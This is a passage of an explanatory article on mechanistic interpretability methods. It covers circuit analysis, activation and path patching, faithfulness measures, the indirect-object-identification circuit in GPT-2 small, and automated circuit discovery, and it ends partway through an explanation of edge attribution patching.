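# Circuit analysis and self-influence functions for tracing multi-step reasoning in transformer language models

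## What does it mean to trace a reasoning path inside a transformer?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network turns an input into an output by studying the network's internal numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Circuit analysis, one of the field's main methods, looks for the few components of the network that carry out a single narrow behaviour. Self-influence functions come from robust statistics and measure how strongly a model's fit to an example depends on having trained on that example.

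In *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025) combined circuit analysis with self-influence functions. They located circuits in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and computed self-influence scores for the words of a sentence at each layer of a circuit. They interpreted the changes in those scores from layer to layer as the model's "thought process". Whether the scores support that interpretation depends on what a layer is, what a circuit is, and what it takes to show that a component matters to an answer.

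### One sentence on its way through GPT-2

Nearly every reader will finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a task from such sentences called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to supply the name that occurs only once. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects, and labelled the positions that matter. IO is the indirect object (Mary), S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject (John), and END is the last word of the input, "to", where the model has to produce its answer.

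GPT-2 small, the version they studied, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every name in the dataset is one token long, so that positions line up across sentences. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position to get the token's embedding.

From here on, each position has its own running total, the residual stream. The model has 12 layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. Heads and MLPs take the running total as input and add their results back to it. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. No layer replaces the total, though a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

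Attention heads, 12 to a layer, are the only components that move information between positions. A head working on END computes a "query" vector from END's total and a "key" vector from the total at every position so far. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions into END's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, with one pair of matrices determining where the information comes from and another determining what information arrives. If a head puts most of its weight on IO and copies the identity of the token there, it adds a component to END's total that favours "Mary".

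GPT-2's attention heads read only from the current and earlier positions, so the vector at "Mary" contains no information about later words. The repetition of "John" is first detectable at S2, the second "John". A head that detects it there writes the result to the vector at S2, and heads in later layers move it to END. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 heads that pass information along in roughly this way.

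MLPs work on each position separately, and researchers understand them less well than attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in their main experiments. In other tests, the model still performed well when they knocked out any single MLP except the first, but it could not do the task at all when they knocked out every MLP after the first. A circuit made only of heads therefore shows how information travels through the model but leaves much of the computation unexplained.

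After the last layer the model rescales END's total and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for each of about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities, so the ratio between two names depends only on the gap between their logits:

$$\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})} = e^{\,z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}}$$

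The exponent is the logit difference, the usual measure of performance on IOI. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56. A difference of that size means the model gives Mary about 35 times the probability it gives John. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of sentences, but the correct name's probability averaged only 49% because many other words can follow "to".

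Logit difference has advantages over probability as a measure of a component's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that always subtracts one from the logit of a repeated name. This adds one to the logit difference whatever the rest of the model is doing, but its effect on the probability depends heavily on the starting point. The logit difference also ignores components that raise both names equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the same measure, partly because it can pick up components that work against the right answer. However, the difference also grows when the wrong name's score falls, so an experiment that only damages the model can look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two names' scores separately.

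### Circuits, ablation and patching

To define a circuit, researchers first represent the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input embedding and the output logits, and an edge connects two nodes when the output of one is part of the input to the other. Because all outputs pass through the residual stream, each node feeds every node in later layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This number follows from the architecture if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, with 31,320 edges ending in heads, 1,014 in MLPs and 157 in the logits. Since a node's input is a sum of earlier outputs, an experimenter can cut a single edge by replacing one term of the sum and leaving the others unchanged.

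A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim is responsible for some behaviour. They test the claim by ablation, which means removing information from parts of the model. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is crude, because later components may rely on the average level of that output, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference sentences. This removes whatever varies among the sentences and keeps what is constant. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice, which the task depends on. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on one other input.

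That last method is a case of activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones, and measures the change in the output. In each matched pair of prompts, the clean one calls for the behaviour and the corrupted one lacks the information needed for it. Hanna and colleagues corrupt an IOI sentence by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves John and Mary about equally likely. Other corruptions can be used to answer different questions. The table adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the sentence above.

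| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … Sally | No name repeats | Components that respond to the repetition |
| Mary, John … Mary | The answer is John, in second place | The indirect object's identity and position |
| John, Mary … Mary | The answer is John, still in first place | The indirect object's identity only |
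| Alice, Bob … Charlie | All the names, and the repetition | All components that handle the names |

The experiment can't reveal a component that behaves the same on both prompts. For example, a head that only detects that some name should follow "gave a drink to" would show no effect in any of these rows, no matter how much the model depends on it.

The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose the right answer requires both components A and B. Pasting A's corrupted output into a clean run ("noising") breaks the behaviour, but pasting A's clean output into a corrupted run ("denoising") doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough by itself, noising A changes nothing, because B is still intact, and denoising A restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of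 whether it is sufficient, and warn that neither result implies the other.

### Faithfulness as a number

Having found a candidate circuit, one wants to know how much of the model's performance it accounts for. Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean prompts but give every edge outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted run. They score what survives as

$$\text{normalised faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

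where *m* is the circuit's score in this test, *b* the whole model's score on clean prompts and *b′* its score on corrupted ones. Say the intact model has a logit difference of 3.5 on clean prompts and 0.1 on corrupted ones, and the circuit manages 3.0. Its faithfulness is 2.9 / 3.4, or about 0.85, which is the level Hanna and colleagues aim for. A circuit that scored 3.9 would come out at 1.12. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, and it counts as a deviation: the target is 1, not the highest number available.

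The corrupted baseline can make a circuit look better than it is. If the corrupted prompts made John the right answer, *b′* might be −3.5, and a circuit score of 3.0 would then give 6.5 / 7, or 0.93, though in practice *m* would shift as well. This makes percentages from different papers hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, but their figure is a plain ratio of logit differences, about 3.10 / 3.56, and they mean-ablated heads rather than corrupting edges.

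Nor does a high score show that the rest of the model is idle. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) pairs the same formula with a second one that corrupts the circuit and keeps everything else clean:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{b - r}{b - b'}$$

Here *r* is the score that remains. If *r* were 1.8 in the example above, necessity would be 1.7 / 3.4 = 0.5, so half of the performance would remain without the circuit, whose faithfulness was 0.85.

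### Layers, positions and written steps

"Multi-step reasoning" is ambiguous when applied to transformers, because people use "step" for a token position, a layer, or a line of reasoning that the model writes out. Positions follow the order of the sentence, from IO to S1 to S2 to END. Layers set the order of computation within a single pass, in which GPT-2 processes all positions of the prompt in parallel through each of its twelve layers in turn. Written steps are text that the model generates before it answers. For example, it might write "John is the one giving, so Mary receives the drink". Each token it writes is added to the input and triggers another full pass through the layers, so writing out steps gives the model more computation than a single pass with its fixed number of layers can provide.

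In IOI, the model writes only one token, so any reasoning happens inside a single forward pass. Zhang and colleagues ask in their introduction about the thought process of large models in general, but they measure how the tokens' scores compare at successive layers of a circuit. Such results don't directly show whether a written explanation reflects the computation behind it.

A layer is also not a natural unit of reasoning. The 12 heads in one layer may do unrelated things, and heads with the same function may be in different layers, as they are in several head groups of the IOI circuit.

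### What a map can claim

If a map of GPT-2 marks a component as important to IOI, the mark might mean that the component's activity correlates with the answer, that the model needs the component to produce the answer, or that the component carries out a particular part of the algorithm. These claims differ greatly in strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a related ladder from the study of causation, with associations at the bottom, the effects of interventions above them, and counterfactuals about a particular case at the top. Under the paper's rule, evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next rung up.

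Correlation is the least demanding kind of evidence, since it only requires comparing internal activity with the answers over many prompts, without changing anything in the model. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that could be trained to predict from END's vector which name occurred twice. If it succeeds, the vector contains that information. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers and note that detecting information does not explain how the model uses it. The model may not use it at all, because the residual stream carries contributions forward whether or not any later component reads them.

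To show that the model needs a component, researchers have to ablate it and check that the logit difference falls. The result holds only for the prompts and kind of ablation tested. Ablation can also make a component seem less important than it is. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three heads that contribute most directly to the right name, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

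Researchers disagree somewhat about what such experiments can show. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching identifies something sufficient to control the behaviour, whereas necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a specific input, which requires a model of what stays fixed. Yet they endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions as a practical step towards closing the gap between sufficiency and necessity. Much of the dispute seems to be about scope. Noising can show that the undisturbed model's performance depends on a component, on average over the tested prompts, but not that nothing else would have served the same function.

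The claim about the algorithm is the hardest to support. Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names, discards any that are repeated, and outputs the one that is left. A rival rule would be to output the name of whoever is not doing the giving. Both rules give the same output on every ordinary IOI sentence, so accuracy and faithfulness on those sentences cannot show which one the model uses. An experiment could distinguish them by locating an intermediate quantity that one rule uses, such as which name is repeated, changing only that, and getting the output the rule predicts. Testing prompts on which the rules give different outputs also helps.

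Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats Mary too ("Mary had a good day"), which leaves the first rule with no name to output while the second still gives Mary. The model then ranked John above Mary in 23% of cases, against less than 1% normally, and the logit difference fell to 1.23. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the error rate stayed at 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Repetition therefore matters, but the model still ranked Mary higher in more than three-quarters of cases, which the three-line algorithm does not explain.

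Papers often blur these strengths of claim. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They graded claims by verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording rather than false findings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and its audit of ten papers includes the IOI circuit study. Zhang and colleagues' wording is fairly clear. They write in their abstract that the circuits "reveal a human-interpretable reasoning process used by the model". This is a claim about the model's algorithm, which neither a pattern of scores nor a faithful circuit would be enough to establish.

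## How does GPT-2 small solve the indirect object task?

Wang and colleagues attributed most of GPT-2 small's performance on IOI to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The circuit includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, by their count. It looks less sparse when counted by heads alone, because it uses 18% of the model's 144 heads.

Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9 and the last layer is layer 11. In the table, "S1+1" is the token right after the first "John" ("went" in the example sentence).

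| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signals that the name occurred before, and where |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Records that the word before was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Gives the same signal as the duplicate token heads, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
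| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | IO, S1 or S2, depending on the head | Compensates when the name movers are missing |

### The sentence, layer by layer

The computation starts at S2, the second "John". There, the duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and add a signal about its position to the vector at S2. Head 0.10 attends less selectively than the other two, also putting noticeable weight on the words in between.

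The circuit also gets the same information by a second route, which takes two steps. At "went", the previous token heads attend one position back and record that the word before was "John". At S2, the induction heads match the second "John" against that record and so attend to "went". Elhage and colleagues had already described induction heads as a mechanism for continuing repeated text. After "John went … John", such heads raise the score of "went". In IOI, their output serves as another pointer to S1. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the heads produce it.

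The vector at S2 now holds the pointer, but the answer has to appear at END. The four S-inhibition heads transfer the pointer to END, where they put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2. The information they copy changes the queries of the name movers in layers 9 and 10, so the name movers attend less to S1. The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on IO and add a vector to the total at END that raises the logit of "Mary".

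The S-inhibition output could steer the name movers away from a name ("John") or away from a place in the sentence (wherever the first "John" stood). To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. When the altered sentence swapped the order of the first two names but still repeated "John", the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". When it kept the order but used unrelated names, the logit difference was still 2.45. Six such combinations fit a simple sum, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

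$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here *S*<sub>pos</sub> is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and *S*<sub>tok</sub> is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm omits this difference.

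The position information seems to come from the duplicate token and induction heads. Giving these heads reversed position information produced at least 88% of the drop that the same change caused in the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but not the positions produced less than 8%. This makes sense because the embedding at S2 already contains the name, so no earlier head has to bring it there. The pointer may encode the distance from S2 back to S1, since the logit difference did not change when the S-inhibition output came from sentences with longer openings but the same distance. In comments on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small*, the companion post to the circuit paper, the team call their evidence for this quite small.

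### Path patching: finding the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues found the circuit in the opposite order, starting from the logits. They needed a new method for this, because ordinary activation patching can't separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method and illustrate the problem with a network of two blocks, each of which adds its output to its input:

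$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The first block's output, *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*), appears twice, once directly and once inside the second block. Ordinary patching replaces both copies with the block's output on another input, *x′*. Path patching can replace just one, for example to test whether the second block uses what the first one computes:

$$y_{\text{patched}} = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x')\big)$$

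In GPT-2 the experimenter chooses a "sender" head and a "receiver", such as the query input of a later head, and proceeds as follows.

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, saving all activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with every head's output fixed at its saved value, except the sender's, which comes from the three-name run. The MLPs recompute as usual.
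3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the IOI sentence one last time, substituting only the recorded input at the receiver and letting everything after it recompute.

If the logit difference falls, the receiver was using information from the sender that helps produce the right answer. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Since the MLPs recompute in the second step, a "direct" effect here includes routes through MLPs and excludes only those through other heads.

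"Interpretability in the Wild" took the final vector at END as the first receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, which identified them as name movers. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, which identified them as negative name movers. To find what determines where the name movers attend, the paper made their queries the next receivers, because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task. This identified the four S-inhibition heads. With the values of those heads as receivers, patching identified 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 at S2. With the keys of the induction heads as receivers, it identified the two previous token heads. The remaining three early heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) appeared only when the keys of the S-inhibition heads were the receivers, and they have weaker or more diffuse attention patterns than the others.

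The search's results depend on which sentences are used to compute the replacement values. According to the companion post, the team at first ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over IOI sentences. Those averages preserve the fact that a name is repeated, so the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to matter little.

The same procedure has worked on GPT-2 medium, a larger model, where *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports mover heads, three inhibition heads that control the mover heads' queries, and induction and duplicate token heads earlier in the circuit. Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at that model had suggested a more complicated circuit, since some of the heads that directly affected the logits did not attend to either name. Other researchers have since automated much of this kind of search.

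### Do the heads do what their names suggest?

Path patching shows that a head matters along some route, but not what the head computes. Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names in two ways. Across 500 sentences, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They also took the vector at a name just after the first MLP, passed it through the head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only there, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This "copy score" uses the head's weights and doesn't depend on IOI sentences, which makes it fairly strong evidence.

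Wang and colleagues tested the earlier heads on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. The two previous token heads had the highest scores in the model for attending one position back. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token. These tests confirm where the heads attend, but not that the duplicate token heads copy position information. Wang and colleagues say they skipped the necessary checks on the weights for lack of time.

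The negative name movers behave like name movers with the sign reversed. With the sign of their output flipped, their copy score is 98%. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific mechanism. If earlier components already predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", a simple copying mechanism might predict "love" again, and head 10.7 lowers that prediction, which leaves more probability for "war".

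McDougall and colleagues removed everything head 10.7 does except suppress copying, and this preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. In IOI, the word that earlier heads predict by copying happens to be correct, so suppressing it lowers the probability of the right answer. The finding is compatible with the original guess of hedging, because suppressing naive copying makes the model's probabilities better calibrated overall. It also explains when the head acts, which the original guess did not.

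### The backup heads

Each class contains several heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. Knocking out the three known ones had reduced the logit difference by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those three knocked out, they found that other heads had taken over their role. Head 10.7, which normally lowers the score of "Mary" relative to "John", now raised it slightly.

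This was the first known example of what researchers now call self-repair, in which later components compensate for damage to earlier ones. The backup name movers are a loosely defined class. Wang and colleagues included the eight heads that had an effect above 2% after the knockout and were not already in another class, and they describe the cutoff as arbitrary. Four resemble ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to S1, and one attends to S2. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, might have led the model to learn to compensate, but they did not test this.

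### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The 26-head circuit's logit difference falls 0.46 short of the full model's. Wang and colleagues compared it with a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the three diffuse early heads and the two negative heads that consistently reduce the logit difference. The naive circuit came within 0.1 of the full model. Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would therefore favor the smaller one and miss the negative heads.

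They therefore added a second test, completeness. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them. A circuit with just one of the two would be perfectly faithful. The omission shows up only if one knocks that mechanism out, since the circuit then fails and the model carries on. So a complete circuit *C* should keep matching the model *M* when both lose the same heads *K*:

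$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

where *F* is the average logit difference. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets *K*, so Wang and colleagues sampled. They tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit passed with small gaps, whereas the naive circuit clearly failed. Then they built up *K* one head at a time, choosing heads so as to make the gap large, and the 26-head circuit failed too. The worst gap was 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's entire logit difference. On this harder search the naive circuit did about as badly.

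The sets that exposed the failure mix heads from different classes. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The result shows that the circuit is incomplete, but Wang and colleagues could not tell from such mixed sets what is missing.

The minimality test checks for the opposite fault, which is including heads that do nothing. Removing a single head often has little effect because others of its class remain, so the experimenter may remove some other heads first. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads already gone, removing 7.3 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 0.43 to 0.24. Every head passed, meaning that for some choice of other heads removed first, removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This standard is lenient because the experimenter picks the most favourable set for each head, and the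 backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 pass with a change of 0.04.

The appendix to this test also shows roughly how much each class of heads matters within the circuit. The logit difference falls to 0.24 without the S-inhibition heads, 0.60 without the duplicate token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads and 1.31 without the previous token heads. Without the two negative heads, it rises to 4.07, higher than the full model's. These figures call for some caution because one entry gives the intact circuit's logit difference as 2.62, while the main text implies 3.10.

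### What the circuit leaves out

The largest omission is the MLPs. Knocking out all but the first reduces the logit difference to −1.1. The first MLP seems to act as an extension of the embedding. The copy score relies on this by starting from vectors that have passed through that MLP, and McDougall and colleagues likewise treat its output as the model's "effective embedding". The later MLPs' contribution as a group remains unexplained.

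A co-author later quantified this with causal scrubbing, in a comment on the companion post. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the difference shouldn't matter. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference when all MLPs along its paths operated normally, and 22% when only direct connections between heads counted as part of the circuit. In both cases the standard deviation was larger than the average, so the circuit's performance varied widely from sentence to sentence. These results make the 87% from the original faithfulness test look much less reliable.

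Wang and colleagues also do not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. This gap matters for sentences in which both names occur twice. Their distractor sentence ("Mary had a good day") caused errors in 23% of cases, but other ways of repeating the name do much less harm. In one example from *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), "Mary was happy" stands between the two clauses, and the model still supplies the right name with about 89% confidence. A forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, describes a test in which the second "Mary" was part of the place name "Mary Park". Across 128 matched pairs of prompts, the model preferred the right name 94.5% of the time, compared with 95.4% when the park had a neutral name.

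In the "Mary Park" test, the duplicate token heads responded to the second "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject, but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". With the distractor sentences, Wang and colleagues had seen the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well. The model seems to suppress only the repeated name that the S-inhibition heads attend to, not all repeated names. If so, the circuit describes the model better than the three-step algorithm does. But the forum post reports only attention patterns, with no patching, and nobody knows yet what determines which repeated name the S-inhibition heads attend to.

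### Why a 2026 audit reports 79.7% accuracy

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and reported 79.7% accuracy. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues' figure was 99.3%. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the two teams' prompts and scoring methods.

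Wang and colleagues compare only the logits of the two names, so the model succeeds whenever "Mary" scores higher than "John", even if another word scores higher than both. The audit had the model generate its most likely continuation and counted a success only if the first word was exactly the right name. A continuation such as "to the manager" therefore fails, although the model may have ranked Mary far above John. This can easily happen, because the correct name's average probability on Wang and colleagues' prompts was only 49%.

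The prompts account for much of the rest. The audit's generator chose among eight objects, one of which was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that phrase but only 19 of the other 255, so without the keys its accuracy would have been 92.5%. This is probably because people in ordinary text often give the keys to "the" somebody or "his" somebody, so the most probable next word isn't a name. Wang and colleagues' templates introduce each object with "a", which rules out "the keys". Accuracy also varied with the random draw of prompts, from 79.7% to 85.7% over five seeds, and the headline figure is the lowest of the five.

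An independent check with Wang and colleagues' scoring rule supports the higher number. For the blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on all of the roughly nine million sentences that fit one ordering of the original templates. It scored the wrong name higher in 1.35% of them. The failures cluster on particular names. When the subject is Lisa and the indirect object is Katie, for example, the average logit difference is close to zero. An average of 3.56 over random names hides such cases, and the circuit does not explain them.

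Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi focused mainly on the model's internal activity on the failed prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each ideally tied to one concept. The feature that best separated failures from successes was labeled "cryptographic keys" and was active on the "keys" prompts. Removing it lowered accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, which illustrates that a feature can correlate with failure without causing it.

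### How small can an IOI circuit be?

GPT-2 small learned to handle IOI while learning to predict text in general, so it is unclear whether the task itself needs so many heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task. Each input has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model must output the other name. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences. The models have no MLPs or normalisation, and their vectors have 8 numbers instead of GPT-2 small's 768.

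A single layer with one head fails. It attends about equally to both names and gives each a probability of about 0.5. With two heads in the same layer, and the same number of parameters, the model solves every sequence. The first head adds roughly the sum of the two names' directions to the final vector, and the second adds roughly their difference:

$$(\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}) + (\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}) = 2 \times \text{correct}$$

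The wrong name cancels out. Adhikari notes that the heads' roles are not completely separate, because the second head's output also has a component along the sum. On average, the second head attends to the last occurrence of the repeated name and to the name that occurs only once. This is surprising for a single layer, where a name's raw attention score depends only on that name and its position. The names can affect each other's weights only because attention divides each weight by the total.

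Position matters here as it does in GPT-2. Without positional embeddings, the two-head model reached only about 70% accuracy. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which did pass information from the first head to the second. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. The strong effect through the queries resembles how S-inhibition heads control name movers in GPT-2, although the tiny model has no separate heads for each function.

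Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than a task requires, because the same components have to serve many tasks. The experiment is compatible with this explanation, but it changes the task as well as the training. The names always occupy the same positions in the symbolic task, so the model never has to find them in a sentence. Every training batch also contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model would handle new ones. Adhikari did not test longer or more varied inputs, which might require some of the extra steps found in GPT-2.

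## How do automatic methods find a circuit?

With path patching, researchers have to choose each receiver, run the experiment and decide where to look next. An automatic method needs only matched clean and corrupted prompts, a metric and a rule for keeping edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into choosing a behaviour to measure, choosing the units of the graph, and patching until only the necessary connections remain. Its algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), automates the patching, but researchers still have to work out what the remaining heads compute.

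### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC starts with the whole model and removes edges that make little difference to the output. It measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the full model (*p*) and the pruned one (*q*) give to every possible next token *t*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Computing it doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any next-word task.

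1. Order the nodes from the logits back to the input embedding.
2. At the current node, take one incoming edge and replace its activation with the value from the corrupted run.
3. Run the model and measure the KL divergence again. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

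A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

ACDC tests each edge with all earlier removals still in place, so the order of testing can affect the result. If two heads supply the same information, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, and the other then looks essential and stays. Conmy and colleagues start with later layers and higher-numbered heads, and in one of their experiments the order did affect the result.

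Each test requires running the model on the whole set of prompts. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from one template and did not split heads into queries, keys and values. That run took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 processor. Larger runs, which kept more than a tenth of the edges, sometimes took several hours. Bigger models have more edges to test, and each test takes longer.

The 8-minute run found nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, but missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found them, but it also included heads that the original study had not, such as 9.2 and 11.11. ACDC did better on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It selected 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

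Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC by its agreement with such handmade circuits. They varied the threshold, plotted correctly included edges against wrongly included ones, and computed the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, and with HISP, which ranks components by a gradient-based importance score.

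| Method | IOI, KL divergence | IOI, logit difference | Greater-Than, KL divergence | Greater-Than, probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| HISP | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.693 | 0.706 |

ACDC scores higher than the other methods when it uses KL divergence, but its scores drop sharply when it uses the task's own metric. One reason is that an algorithm that tries to keep the logit difference high will remove any head that lowers it, including the negative name movers. Conmy and colleagues found small IOI subgraphs with logit differences above 15, which is so far above the full model's that the subgraphs are unfaithful to it.

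The reference circuits are also imperfect. Wang and colleagues described connections between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues made a list of edges by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next. This gave 1,041 edges for IOI, many of which may do nothing.

### Estimating all the edges at once

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduces edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the results of the separate tests from gradients instead of running them. EAP builds on attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed earlier that year.

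Patching the edge from a sender *u* to a receiver *v* replaces the sender's output *z<sub>u</sub>* with its corrupted value *z′<sub>u</sub>*, which shifts the receiver's input *x<sub>v</sub>* by *z′<sub>u</sub>* − *z<sub>u</sub>*. For a small shift, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the effect on the loss *L*:

$$L(x_v + z'_u - z_u) \approx L(x_v) + (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

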